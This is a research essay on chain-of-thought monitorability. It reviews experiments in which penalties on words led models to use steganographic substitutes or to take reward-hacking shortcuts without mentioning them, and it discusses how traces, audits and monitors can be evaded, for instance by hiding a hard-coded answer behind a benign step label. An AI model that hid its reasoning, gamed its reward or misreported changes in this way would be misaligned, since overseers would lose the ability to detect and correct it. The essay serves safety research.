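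The pilot is weak evidence that traces stay readable when models substitute other words. Models that avoided a word still wrote about the subject in language that an ordinary embedding model could connect to it, rather than in a private code. However, they were answering exam questions, which gave them no incentive to hide their reasoning.

### Obeying a list and hiding a plan

A controlled language only works if the model obeys it, but training the model to obey may also teach it to decide what its trace reveals. A model that has practised rewriting "hard-code" as "make it return the answer the test expects" has learned to say the same thing openly in other words. But it has also practised checking its reasoning for forbidden words, a skill that would help it conceal things.

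The best evidence against this fear is that controllability may consist of at least two abilities. *The First Few Tokens Matter* divides its eight rules into two kinds. Some require a model to add something or change its style, such as numbering sentences or writing in Spanish. The others require it to leave out either a specified word or all first-person words, such as "I" and "my". Some models follow one kind well and the other very badly.

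| Model | Spanish | Capitals | Banned word | No first person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 96% | 75% | 0% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74% | 82% | 0% | 1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 47% | 23% | 57% | 81% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 5% | 14% | 43% | 45% |

Across all twelve models, the scores for adding and restyling had an average rank correlation of 0.61, and the two scores for leaving things out had a correlation of 0.74. The average correlation between the two groups was −0.29, so models that were good at following a style tended, if anything, to be worse at suppressing words.

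The scoring may explain part of this pattern. Instructions to write in Spanish or capitals earn partial credit for the share of the text that complies, but a trace that uses a banned word even once scores zero. A model that writes very long traces could therefore score well on style and badly on suppression without lacking a separate ability to avoid words.

The two groups also differed in how they correlated with monitorability. The difference was clearest on a set of physics questions for which researchers had listed the theorems that lead to a solution. A monitor had to work out from the trace which theorems the model had used. All six scores for adding and restyling correlated positively with the monitor's success (0.29 to 0.74), while the scores for avoiding a word and avoiding the first person correlated negatively (−0.55 and −0.37). On science questions that came with a hint, the monitor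 had to tell whether the hint had influenced the answer. The correlations there were 0.01 to 0.43 for adding and restyling, −0.35 for avoiding a word and −0.13 for avoiding the first person.

The other four tests did not show this contrast clearly, and on one, about moral judgements, every kind of control correlated positively with monitorability. The researchers call all these correlations descriptive only. With only twelve models, even −0.55 falls slightly short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it is one of 48 correlations they calculated. On the physics questions, the monitor's scores for all twelve models were between 87% and 96%, so small measurement errors could change the ranking. The experiment also involved no attempt to evade a monitor.

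Other evidence suggests that the abilities are not fully separate. Fine-tuning on rules of form improved word suppression in Nishimura-Gasparian's experiment, and Astra improved at every type of instruction at once. *The First Few Tokens Matter* also cites an experiment by Haskins, Chughtai and Engels (2026), who trained models on documents about monitoring and found that controllability predicted which models would obscure their reasoning. The ability to begin each sentence with a set marker was predictive, even though it involves adding text, while the ability to change letter case was not.

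Restricting a model to a word list is partly a rule about style and partly a rule about suppression. Writing in controlled English is a style, as writing in Spanish is, and a model could learn it from examples without seeing a list of forbidden words. But models already know Spanish words for everything they need to say, whereas with a short English list they have to find replacements for the missing words. The more often a model has to avoid the word it would naturally use, the more the task resembles suppression.

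This suggests some choices that might reduce the risk, although nobody seems to have tested them. A developer could allow the words a monitor would look for, such as "cheat" and "hack", which the Go-Speech list leaves out, so that the model never practises avoiding them. The developer could also take training examples from honest work and keep every step of the original reasoning in the restricted version. Finally, the developer could measure word suppression and monitorability before and after training, and stop if suppression rose and monitorability fell.

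### Enforcing the list with a token mask

A token mask would avoid much of the dilemma, because it leaves the model's weights unchanged and the model doesn't have to learn to obey anything. The developer could still run the same model without the mask to check whether its controllability was low. Many words consist of several tokens, so the software would have to track which permitted words each new token could still complete, but this is a routine programming problem.

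The mask does not prevent the loss of accuracy, since QwQ scored lower without English words. It may even cause a larger loss than a learned restriction would, because a masked model may begin a sentence that needs a forbidden word and then have to finish it without that word. A model that has learned a restricted style can plan the sentence around the words it has.

Further training could teach the model to reason better under the mask, and judging by the evidence from other languages, it would probably recover much of the lost accuracy. If the developer rewarded only correct answers, this training would put no direct pressure on the model to make its reasoning look harmless. But it would still reward substitutions that led to the right answer, so the model would get a lot of practice at using permitted words in place of forbidden ones, including words that usually mean something else.

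## Penalising words in the reasoning during training

A developer can deduct reward whenever a forbidden word appears in a trace, so that the model learns to avoid the word, instead of blocking it with a mask. Researchers have tried this in small experiments, and the models found other ways to write the same thoughts. At Google, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally extended to a model's reasoning, and the model increasingly took shortcuts without mentioning them. Penalising forbidden words could lead a model to reword its thoughts or to stop mentioning what it does.

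### Replacements that the model still relied on

In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, Skaf and colleagues trained models on three tasks with a reward made of two parts:

reward = score for the answer − penalty for forbidden words in the trace

The models learned to write other strings in place of the forbidden ones and went on solving the tasks by the same method.

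A simplified version of one of the tasks, with invented numbers, shows why training has this effect. A coin starts heads up, eight people in turn either flip it or leave it alone, and the model must answer which side is up at the end. The model gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and loses 0.05 each time it writes "heads" or "tails" in its trace.

| What the model does in its trace | Average answer score | Penalty | Total |
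|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "heads" or "tails" after each person | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Leaves out the coin's position and guesses | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Records the position in some other way | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

At the start of training, the model names the side of the coin that is up in almost every trace. Occasionally it records the position differently and gets a higher reward than in its other attempts, which makes that way of recording it slightly more likely next time. The reward for correct answers keeps the model writing down the position, because otherwise it would have to guess, while the penalty removes the usual words for it. After enough rounds, most traces record the position without the penalised words.

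The formula rewards a clear paraphrase and an arbitrary label equally, so which one the model learns to use probably depends on what it happens to try early in training. The model may also fail to find a strategy that works. In the real coin-flip experiment, only one of three training runs settled on a successful strategy.

Skaf and colleagues tested whether the model used the replacements or worked out the answer in its activations. They prefilled the trace, writing part of it themselves and letting the model continue from there. Accuracy on the coin-flip task fell from 98% to about 55%, little better than the 50% expected from guessing. The model therefore depended on what the trace contained, at least on this task and in the one run that converged.

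Other models also follow text that someone else has put into their traces. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested three models on questions where their answers included one expected item more than 99% of the time. When the researchers inserted a hint against that item into the trace, the item appeared in less than 15% of the Qwen models' answers. The hints affected DeepSeek-R1 less, with the item appearing in about 26% of its answers after an extreme hint and 44% after a plausible one.

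Skaf and colleagues also penalised the use of some names and held others back for testing. The model replaced the held-out names too, although it had never lost reward for using them. It had learned to replace names in general, so it could also replace words that the developer had never thought of banning. A filter that searches for known replacements would miss the new ones.

The paper calls this steganography because the replacements hid the usual wording while the reasoning continued. But the penalty came from matching strings, and the reward did not depend on fooling a reader. The experiment shows that a model can reword a thought and keep using it in its reasoning. It is weaker evidence that a capable monitor reading whole traces could not have worked out what the new wording meant.

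### Google's accidental penalty

In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (earning the reward without doing the task as intended) accidentally took the model's reasoning into account. The penalty was for this behaviour, not for particular words. They give the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its traces.

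Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small run that was "not part of any production model". During training, solution features that Google associates with shortcuts became 26% more common, while shortcut-related terms became 61% less common in the reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

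The number of suspicious terms fell by more than half, so anyone relying on a keyword filter might have wrongly concluded that the model was cheating less.

The figures also suggest that the model changed its wording in the traces that still mentioned shortcuts. Suppose that the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, about 11 of them silent, there would be 126 by the end, about 46 of them silent. The number mentioned would then have fallen from about 89 to 80, or about 10%, while the terms themselves fell by 61%. This would mean that the remaining mentions were briefer or used other words. The calculation is rough, because features associated with shortcuts are not a count of them.

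Google had a comparable run in which the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty's access to the reasoning caused the decline in the other run. But these were only two small runs, and a different model might respond differently. Cheng reports that Gemini models generally follow instructions about their traces better than OpenAI's models do, so Gemini models may also omit things from their traces more easily.

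### Accidents with no clear damage

OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, published in May 2026, reports that the company also accidentally graded some traces while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with that analysis. The affected graders handled only 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts, and seeing the reasoning had no measurable effect on the scores they gave. OpenAI's general monitorability score stayed fairly constant during the affected training. The review treats this as moderately strong evidence against serious damage.

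The reviewer's main worry is that training could remove rare admissions. If a model mentioned a desire for power in one trace in a thousand, and graders marked down only those traces, it might learn to stop mentioning it. A general monitorability score wouldn't change, because the rest of the model's reasoning would look the same. The reviewer thought it unlikely, at perhaps 3%, that the training had suppressed such concerning material. Even if it had, the model's traces would probably still reveal an attempt to do something damaging, but developers would lose early evidence that the model had bad goals.

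Anthropic has made the same kind of mistake in a larger share of its training. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that an error exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's traces to the reward function and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

OpenAI's result offers little reassurance about a deliberate word penalty. Its graders received a small fraction of the traces, and the reasoning apparently had little effect on their scores, whereas a word penalty would apply to every trace and directly affect the reward. A developer who tried one would also need to check whether rare statements had disappeared, which would mean reading or searching a very large number of traces from before and after the training.

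### Traces that go wrong without any penalty

Leaving the trace ungraded doesn't fully protect it, because the same model writes the trace and the answer. *Output supervision can obfuscate the chain of thought* (2025), by Drori and colleagues, describes two ways that training on answers can affect the reasoning. First, training a model to give harmless-looking answers changes the weights that also produce its traces, so the traces may begin to look harmless too. Second, the answer depends on the trace, so a harmless-looking trace makes a harmless-looking answer more likely, and rewarding the answer also reinforces the trace. Redwood Research thinks this spillover could well matter more than the small amount of accidental grading at OpenAI.

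A faulty reward can also make traces uninformative when nothing encourages the model to look harmless. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained pairs of models that started out identical. One model in each pair earned reward for doing what the prompt asked, and the other earned it for something else. They used three tasks:

- **Length.** The prompt set a maximum number of words, but the faulty reward paid for answers that exceeded it.
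- **Judging.** The model scored two responses that people had liked equally, and the faulty reward paid for favouring the one from Gemini over the one from Claude.
- **Coding.** The prompt asked for a correct program, but the faulty reward paid only for programs that passed some tests and failed others.

By the end of training, the models with faulty rewards did the wrong thing in 87% of cases on average, compared with 5% for the others. A monitor that read their traces flagged only 18% of the wrong answers. On the length task, a model could write three times as much as the prompt allowed, even when its trace was mostly about staying within the limit. On the judging task, the traces rarely discussed which company's model had written a response. Some of the coding traces shrank to phrases such as "Output code".

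Replacing an older, weaker monitor with a stronger one increased detections on the length and coding tasks but not on the judging task, where the traces contained nothing to find. Part of the problem might have been that the prompt contradicted the reward, so Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the length prompt. Monitorability then fell for two of the three models and rose for the third, whose traces listed many topics to cover, which indicated that a long answer was coming.

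Those lists show that a trace can lead to bad behaviour without mentioning it. Yan and Hewitt gave the traces from the length task to the original model, which had never learned to write too much. It exceeded the limit about as often after these traces as after traces that openly stated that aim. A list of topics can consist entirely of ordinary words used in their usual senses, so a restriction on words or senses would not exclude it.

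Adding content to the traces helped. The researchers had a language model compare high-scoring and low-scoring answers and guess what the reward favoured. They put this guess into the prompt for half of the attempts in a new training run, then trained the model to produce the same reasoning without the guess in its prompt. The resulting traces included statements such as "We need to produce buggy solution". The monitor's detection rate rose from 18% to 85%, but the monitor also raised more false alarms, especially about correctly trained models on the judging task.

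These are artificial cases in which a simple trick almost always worked, so the models may have learned to use it without reasoning. Real training rewards are usually right more often. But the results weaken the assumption that a trace stays informative as long as nobody grades it, and they show a failure that a word list would not fix.

### Whether the thought stays in the text

When a penalty removes the usual wording of a thought, the model can express the thought in the trace in some other form (substitution) or leave it out of the trace (omission). If the model omits the thought, it may still act on it.

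Whether a model leaves out the penalised reasoning probably depends on how much its answer relies on writing that reasoning down. A model tracking a coin through many flips needs to record which side is up somewhere, so it gets fewer answers right if it omits those steps. Deciding to take a shortcut may require hardly any reasoning. For example, a coding agent can hard-code the number that a test expects without first explaining in its trace that this is cheating. If training penalises the explanation, the agent can drop it and the shortcut will work just as well.

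Skaf and colleagues penalised particular strings, so a model could avoid the penalty by using any other string. If a grader reads for meaning, as a language model would, a clear paraphrase of an admission can lose as much reward as the original, so the model can avoid the penalty only by omitting the admission or obscuring it. This difference would explain why Skaf and colleagues found replacements while Google found more silent shortcuts, but it is only one possible explanation, since the models, tasks and penalties also differed.

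It also suggests that omission will become more common as models get better at reasoning without a trace, so a penalty that once made a model paraphrase its reasoning might later make it leave that reasoning out.

When a model substitutes other words for the penalised ones, its trace still contains information a monitor can use. If the replacement is an ordinary paraphrase, a monitor that reads for meaning can understand it straight away. If the replacement has a private meaning, a developer can still discover that it matters by changing it and checking whether the answer changes, as in the coin-flip test. The developer could also give the trace to a copy of the model from before the training. If the trained model can use the trace but the earlier copy can't, some of the words have probably acquired a meaning that other readers don't share. This check would produce some false alarms, because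 the trained model may just be better at the task.

None of these checks recovers a thought that the model left out. A monitor has to look at what the model did, for instance by comparing the program it wrote with the reason it gave for each change. Restricting vocabulary doesn't help with that, and it could lead the model to leave out thoughts that are awkward to express.

### Penalties that do not target a topic

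A word list differs from Google's penalty because it forbids words without forbidding any particular thought. A penalty on signs of cheating is content-targeted, since admitting to cheating lowers the model's reward however the admission is worded. A general word list is content-neutral, so a model can admit to cheating as freely as it can describe an honest fix, as long as it uses permitted words.

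This difference should make omission less likely. Yan and Hewitt cite *Aligned, orthogonal or in-conflict* (2026), by Kaufmann and colleagues, as finding that traces can become obscure when the reward for the trace conflicts with the reward for the output. Google's penalty created such a conflict whenever a shortcut increased the output reward, because describing the shortcut openly reduced the reward for taking it. A word list creates much less conflict if the model can easily say the same thing another way. DeepSeek's language reward did not create such a conflict, but DeepSeek did not measure whether it affected what the traces disclosed.

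A list can still target particular topics by accident. Nobody chose the Go-Speech list with monitoring in mind, but it lacks words such as "hack" and "cheat", so a penalty for words outside it would fall more heavily on a confession of cheating than on an ordinary description of the same work. It would also fall more heavily on any other topic whose usual vocabulary is missing, including most of chemistry and computer security.

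If the developer also penalises long traces, this unevenness can lead the model to omit some thoughts altogether. "Hard-code" is one word, while "make it return the answer the test expects" is eight. The longer, permitted version adds to the length penalty, and the model may drop it because the shortcut works without it. The model is more likely to keep a thought that the answer depends on, since omitting it would lead to more wrong answers. Together, the two penalties would therefore tend to preserve calculations and remove remarks about motives, which are often what a monitor most needs. A developer could reduce this risk by measuring length in a way that ignores the extra words a paraphrase needs, or by not penalising length at all.

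Skaf and colleagues' result about names applies to a word list more directly than Google's result does. Their penalty also matched strings, and the models expressed the same thoughts in different words. A list of permitted words penalises nearly the whole vocabulary, so the model would get far more practice at finding replacements and would probably learn a more general habit. Many replacements may be plain paraphrases, because the penalty gives the model no incentive to obscure its meaning. Some could still be unclear, since the penalty doesn't reward clarity either, and the models that wrote Gwern's explanations gave ordinary words new meanings without any incentive to hide what they meant.

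A small list of permitted words also makes it harder to spot a private substitute for a banned one. If a developer bans only a handful of words, an odd substitute may stand out in otherwise normal text. When the whole trace consists of common words used in unusual ways, readers expect some strangeness and may overlook the one phrase that matters. Declared meanings would help, provided that the developer does not simply reward the presence of a declaration, because a model could earn that reward with a definition unrelated to how it uses the word.

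An experiment could measure how much it matters which words are penalised. A developer would train three copies of a model on tasks with known shortcuts. One copy would have no restriction, another would lose reward for using any of fifty common words related to cheating, and the third would lose reward for using any of fifty equally common words on unrelated subjects. The developer would then compare how often each copy took a shortcut and how often it did so without any mention that a careful reader could recognise. If unmentioned shortcuts were more common in both restricted copies than in the unrestricted one, that would be evidence against word lists in general. If they were more common only in the copy penalised for words related to cheating, that would suggest that a developer could avoid much of the problem by allowing those words.

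## Naming each reasoning step from a fixed list

A developer can require the model to label each reasoning step with a name from a short list, instead of restricting the words in the trace. The model can still use any word inside a step, so it gets no practice at finding substitutes for forbidden words. Software can use the labels to check whether the model took every step the task requires, which it could not do with only a list of permitted words.

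### A trace with named steps

Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*, trained Semi-Structured Reasoning Models. Each kind of task has its own list of step names, and the model writes each step as a name from that list with the step's inputs and output. The invented trace below uses this format to calculate a CURB-65 score, which rates the severity of pneumonia by giving one point for each of five signs.

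```
find_rules("CURB-65") -> ["confused", "urea above 7",
    "30 or more breaths a minute", "low blood pressure", "aged 65 or over"]
check_rule("confused", "does not know what day it is") -> 1
check_rule("urea above 7", "urea is 5.2") -> 0
check_rule("30 or more breaths a minute", "32 breaths a minute") -> 1
check_rule("low blood pressure", "blood pressure is 118/74") -> 0
check_rule("aged 65 or over", "aged 72") -> 1
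add_points([1, 0, 1, 0, 1]) -> 3
```

No program runs this Python-like trace. The model writes both the inputs and the outputs, so it could wrongly write that a 72-year-old scores 0 for age. Software can translate whole sentences of Attempto Controlled English into logic, but here it can rely only on the outline. For example, it can count five checks but can't determine whether not knowing the day is good evidence of confusion.

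### Training and accuracy

Leng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B in two stages. They first fine-tuned it on example traces with named steps, then used reinforcement learning to reward both correct formatting and correct answers. They checked the format with regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text.

The format reward grades only the trace's layout, so, like a general word list, it gives the model no direct incentive to hide a shortcut. It also doesn't reward the model for making the contents of a step true.

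To measure the effect on accuracy, the researchers trained the same model to reason in free text.

| Test | Named steps | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based medical calculations | 43.2% | 38.4% |
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 34.3% | 38.4% |
| Overall | 59.9% | 59.1% |

Overall, the format did not reduce accuracy. It improved accuracy on the medical calculations, where every problem follows much the same procedure, and may have lowered it on the GPQA science questions, which have no procedure in common. The drop on GPQA could easily be chance, though. Both scores are consistent with the 198-question version of the test, on which the gap would be eight questions.

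Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did far better on mathematics than the model with named steps. Most of that gap probably comes from training, since the distilled models learned from the long traces of a much larger model. But those traces are full of false starts and second thoughts, and the comparison doesn't show whether a model could reason that way with a fixed list of steps. The restrictions that reduced accuracy the most elsewhere, such as reasoning in an unfamiliar language, also reduced it the most on hard mathematics.

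### Structured audits

A structured audit is a check that someone writes by hand for a particular task. One audit for the medical calculations compares the number of rules the model found with the number it evaluated. In the pneumonia trace, both counts are five, so the trace passes. If the model had forgotten the patient's age and written `add_points([1, 0, 1, 0]) -> 2`, the audit would count five rules found but only four evaluated and flag the trace, and the person running it wouldn't need to know any medicine.

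About 14% of the traces failed this check. Their answers were right 21% of the time, compared with 47% for the traces that passed. A hospital that set aside the failed traces would get 47% accuracy on the rest, up from about 43% across all traces. But the check would catch only about a fifth of the wrong answers.

The audit misses many errors because it takes both the number of rules listed and the number checked from the trace. If the model leaves age out of its list and checks the other four rules, the counts agree. They also agree if it checks all five rules and gets one wrong. A stricter audit could compare the model's list with the published rules for the score, but someone would have to supply the correct list for every calculation.

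### Typicality audits

Leng and colleagues also tried a typicality audit, which needs no handwritten rule. It reduces each trace to its sequence of step names, fits a statistical model to many such sequences, and flags traces with improbable sequences. They found that this also helps identify likely errors.

A simple model of this kind multiplies the probability of each step given the step before it:

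P(trace) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | step 2) × …

Suppose that in past traces the model followed `find_rules` with `check_rule` 95% of the time and with `add_points` 1% of the time. Suppose it also followed `check_rule` with another `check_rule` 80% of the time and with `add_points` 19% of the time. A trace that goes straight from `find_rules` to `add_points` would then be about one-seventh as probable as the full pneumonia trace, even though it is much shorter, so an auditor would want to look at it.

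The same model would miss the forgotten check, because a trace with four checks has one fewer factor of 0.8 than a trace with five and is therefore slightly more probable. Finding the error requires knowing that the two counts should match, which the structured audit checks.

A typicality audit also treats whatever is common as normal. If a model takes the same shortcut in most of its traces, the shortcut becomes part of the typical pattern, and the audit may flag an honest trace instead. A developer could avoid this by fitting the statistics to traces that people have already checked.

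### What the order of steps can reveal

Cui and colleagues trained markers into ordinary traces, and their results are separate evidence that an outline can be informative without the text. In one experiment, a small monitor had to decide when to stop a model working on AIME problems. The monitor saw only the sequence of the model's working answers and the number of lines of reasoning between them, and it learned to cut up to half of the wasted tokens. When the monitor saw the full reasoning instead, it learned to stop the model just before the model would have stopped anyway, and it was much worse at recognising attempts that were making no progress.

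A marker is useful to a monitor only if it matches what the model does next. Cui and colleagues tested this by replacing "continue" with "stop", or the reverse, and letting the model generate from there. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B followed the new marker.

| Task | Forced to continue | Forced to stop |
|---|---|---|
| AIME mathematics | 30.9% | 100% |
| Cooking game | 84.0% | 55.0% |
| Grid game with hazards | 97.0% | 100% |

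The same training produced a marker that was reliable on one task but not on another. In the cooking game, the model almost never followed "stop" near the start of its reasoning, probably because it had learned that the marker comes only after a certain amount of text. Even when it continued on AIME, it never changed its answer. A developer who relies on step names would need to test every name this way on every kind of task.

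Announcing intermediate results can also disrupt the reasoning. Cui and colleagues gave an untrained model 100 partial traces. Each contained one working answer and the reasoning that had led the trained model to a second, but the untrained model repeated the first answer 73% of the time. They think this fixation is why prompting and reinforcement learning failed to teach the markers. Fine-tuning worked, but only for a while. Early versions of the fine-tuned model did worse than the original, intermediate versions matched or beat it, and later versions got worse again.

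The rule-based program that made the grid game safer depended less on the markers being truthful, since it would catch an unsafe final action even if a marker was misleading. It found a safe alternative in more than 80% of the traces that ended in an unsafe choice. But the average reward, ignoring violations, fell from 4.64 to 3.99, presumably because the model had been earning some of it by crossing hazards.

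### Checking steps against a computed solution

Software can check much more than the outline if it can solve the problem itself. *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) uses eight tasks, each with a standard solution method, such as factoring a number or listing every order of a set of items. The researchers told reasoning models how to format each step, then used a program to compare the steps with a trace it had computed.

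One of the tasks was the 24 game, in which players combine four numbers to make 24. A model records each attempt in a fixed form, such as `ATTEMPT(12 + 13 - 8 + 2) == 19`, and writes freely in between. This makes some errors easy to find. Claude Sonnet 3.7 kept repeating that failed attempt before it found a solution, and QwQ-32B repeated one loop 90 times and ran out of tokens. When Lu and colleagues asked Sonnet to list everything it had tried, it listed only a small fraction of its attempts, so a model's summary of its reasoning is a poor substitute for the recorded attempts.

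Checks on the steps can find faults that checks on the answer miss. Lu and colleagues illustrate this with a model searching a tree of yes-or-no choices. At each choice, it keeps both branches in view with probability *q* and otherwise overlooks one. If the tree has depth *d* and contains *m* solutions, the chance of finding at least one is:

p = 1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m

With *q* at 0.95 and ten solutions, the model succeeds 99% of the time at a depth of 20 but only 57% at a depth of 50. It already overlooks large parts of the tree at a depth of 20, though its success rate doesn't show it. All six models the researchers tested, including OpenAI's o3, a leading model in 2025, showed the same kind of decline when asked to list every ordering of larger and larger sets.

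In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) measured how much a program misses if it checks a trace without comparing it with the problem. They trained small models from scratch on artificial word problems, using only correct traces in a fixed format. Each sentence of a trace defines one quantity and calculates it from earlier ones. The quantities each step should use are known, so a program can check every step exactly.

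In one problem, each salt marsh has 21 manatees, and each manatee has 21 salivary glands and 18 ilea (parts of the intestine). To count a manatee's organs, the model must add the number of glands to the number of ilea. If it uses the number of manatees instead of the number of glands, it still adds 21 and 18. The format and arithmetic are correct, so a reader can find the mistake only by comparing the step with the problem.

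| Operations needed | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid trace | Share of those traces that pass every check on the trace alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (the most in training) | 98.8% | 0.5% | 95.0% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% | 78.1% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% | 51.2% |

Correct answers almost always came with valid traces on problems like those in training, but nearly a third of correct answers to the hardest problems had invalid traces. This happened even though the models had never seen an invalid trace and had no incentive to hide anything. The standard for validity is strict, and almost half of the invalid traces at 23 operations failed only because they broke the format. Some of those may contain sound reasoning. The rest would have passed an audit that counted steps and checked sums.

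These models have only 124 million parameters, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. The pattern matters more, because a developer who tests an audit on familiar problems could find it nearly perfect and then rely on it for harder ones, where the traces are less trustworthy.

### Valid form without relevant content

A model can write well-formed steps that have nothing to do with its problem. Puduppully and colleagues trained some models on traces taken from other problems. Every trace these models wrote belonged to a different problem, yet they answered 82% of problems of familiar length correctly. The irrelevant steps did not help, since a model trained without traces scored 88%. On longer problems, the models with irrelevant traces barely outperformed a program that always answers zero.

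Irrelevant steps did help in an experiment with mazes. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models with a vocabulary of 944 tokens to reproduce the steps of A\*, a standard algorithm for finding short paths. The traces contain no free text, just two kinds of step, "create" and "close", each followed by a position and two distances. On one type of maze, models trained on correct traces solved 79.9%, models trained on traces from other mazes solved 83.3%, and models trained without traces solved 10.0%.

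Nobody has fully explained this result. Valmeekam and colleagues found that accuracy fell when only some of the training traces came from the wrong maze and recovered when nearly all of them did, which suggests that consistency mattered more than meaning. The extra tokens may also have let the models do more computation, as irrelevant text does for some larger models. Either way, restricting a trace to two step names and some numbers did not make it describe how the model found the path.

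The verifier rejected every one of these traces, but a person might be fooled by them because each line has the right form and mentions plausible positions. The risk is greatest where no verifier exists and a reader relies on how orderly the trace looks.

Later training can also make valid traces less common. Valmeekam and colleagues took two models trained on correct traces and rewarded them for solving mazes, whatever their traces contained. One model's accuracy on the type of maze it was trained on rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct solutions with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. About 98% of the other model's traces were valid both before and after. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) argues against expecting this kind of training to make traces more valid, because it favours whatever text came before a correct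 answer, valid or not.

One remedy is to reward valid steps directly. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (Chen, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) does this for logic problems by having the model write structured steps that software can verify, and reports more reliable reasoning without a loss of accuracy. This reward puts pressure on the content of the trace, but unlike a penalty on suspicious words, it can't be satisfied by leaving out a step that the conclusion needs. The model could still give a valid derivation for a decision that it made for some other reason.

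### Mistakes, intentions and the choice of list

These checks all look for errors, but a model that deliberately takes a shortcut may make none. Suppose a coding agent labels its steps `read_failure`, `find_cause`, `change_code` and `run_test`. An agent that repairs the bug and one that hard-codes the expected total would both use these steps in this order. The counts would match and the sequence would be typical. Any difference would be in the free text inside `change_code`, where the dishonest agent could hide the shortcut by writing "corrects the total".

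Named steps would still make a monitor's job easier, because they show it which line to compare with the program. A developer could also design an audit that checks the number of steps in the trace against a count made outside it. Software can list every change the agent made to the files and require a `change_code` step, with a reason, for each. An agent that wanted to hide a change could then no longer leave it out of the trace. It would have to give a false reason for a change that the monitor can inspect, which is easier to catch than an omission. No one seems to have tested such an audit on a model with something to hide.

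The list must also cover everything the model needs to think about. An agent may need to consider whether the test is wrong, or what the user would want, and none of the four names fits those thoughts. It would have to put them under an unsuitable name or, worse for monitoring, leave them out. Adding a step called `other` would solve this but make the trace less structured. The monitor could read steps labeled `other` with extra care.

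Writing a suitable list is easiest for a narrow job. Lu and colleagues needed separate formatting rules for each of their eight tasks. Researchers at Meta use a broader form for coding agents that judge a program without running it. VentureBeat reports that the agent has to state its premises, trace the paths the program would take and derive a conclusion before it answers, and that this makes its judgements more accurate. These headings would suit many kinds of analysis, but they are too general for software to determine how many steps there should be.

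For tasks with no suitable list, a developer can let the model write freely and add the structure later. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* describes software that turns ordinary traces from logic puzzles into graphs linking each claim to the earlier claims it depends on. Like translating a finished trace, this leaves the model's reasoning unchanged. But the conversion can introduce errors, and the graph will omit any claim the model never wrote down.

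## Rewriting the reasoning to remove hidden information

A model that must reason in named steps can still choose the wording within each step, and it could use those choices to hide information in text that looks ordinary. Restricting the vocabulary limits those choices. Having a second model rewrite the trace limits them further, but the rewriting can also damage the reasoning.

### The arithmetic of a smaller vocabulary

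One bit of information settles one yes-or-no question. A free choice among V words carries at most log₂(V) bits:

log₂(50,000) ≈ 15.6 bits per word

log₂(996) ≈ 10.0 bits per word

Cutting the vocabulary from 50,000 words to the 996 on the Go-Speech list lowers the maximum information per word by only about 36%, so text that is 57% longer can hold as much as before. Controlled English can easily run that much longer. For example, the instruction to test for leaks became 60% longer in Simplified Technical English.

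The ceiling is also the wrong measure, because a model could reach it only by choosing words at random, which would not solve the problem and would look suspicious. *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) measured how much choice a model has in practice. Llama 2, an early open model, answered mathematics questions in about 800 characters on average, and its choices came to 521 bits per answer. At six characters a word, the ceiling for an answer of that length would be around 2,100 bits, so the model used about a quarter of it. Part of that quarter came from choosing what to say rather than how to say it.

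### Many wordings for one meaning

A hidden message has to fit into choices that don't change what the text openly means. The room for it is:

room = H(text | meaning)

H stands for entropy, the average amount of choice in bits, and the bar means "given". The formula measures how much choice remains once the meaning is fixed. If N wordings are acceptable and equally likely, it equals log₂(N).

Suppose a coding agent has to report the results of three unrelated tests, with one sentence for each. Four verbs would work equally well in each sentence. The agent can also put the sentences in any order, include or omit a summary, and mention any two of four further checks.

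| Choice | Options in free English | Options with one word per meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Verbs in the three sentences | 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 | 1 |
| Order of the sentences | 6 | 6 |
| With or without a summary | 2 | 2 |
| Which two further checks to mention | 6 | 6 |
| Possible reports | 4,608 | 72 |
| Room for a hidden message | 12.2 bits | 6.2 bits |

Allowing only one word per meaning, as the dictionary of Simplified Technical English does for many synonyms, removes about half the room for hidden information in this example. Further rules could set the order and require a summary. But no rule about language can determine which checks are worth mentioning, because that depends on the problem.

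A word list on its own may even give an agent more room to hide information in its choice of wording. Programmers have a standard term for hard-coding an answer, so an agent that may use the term has little choice of wording. If the list excludes that term, the agent can describe the same act in dozens of ways.

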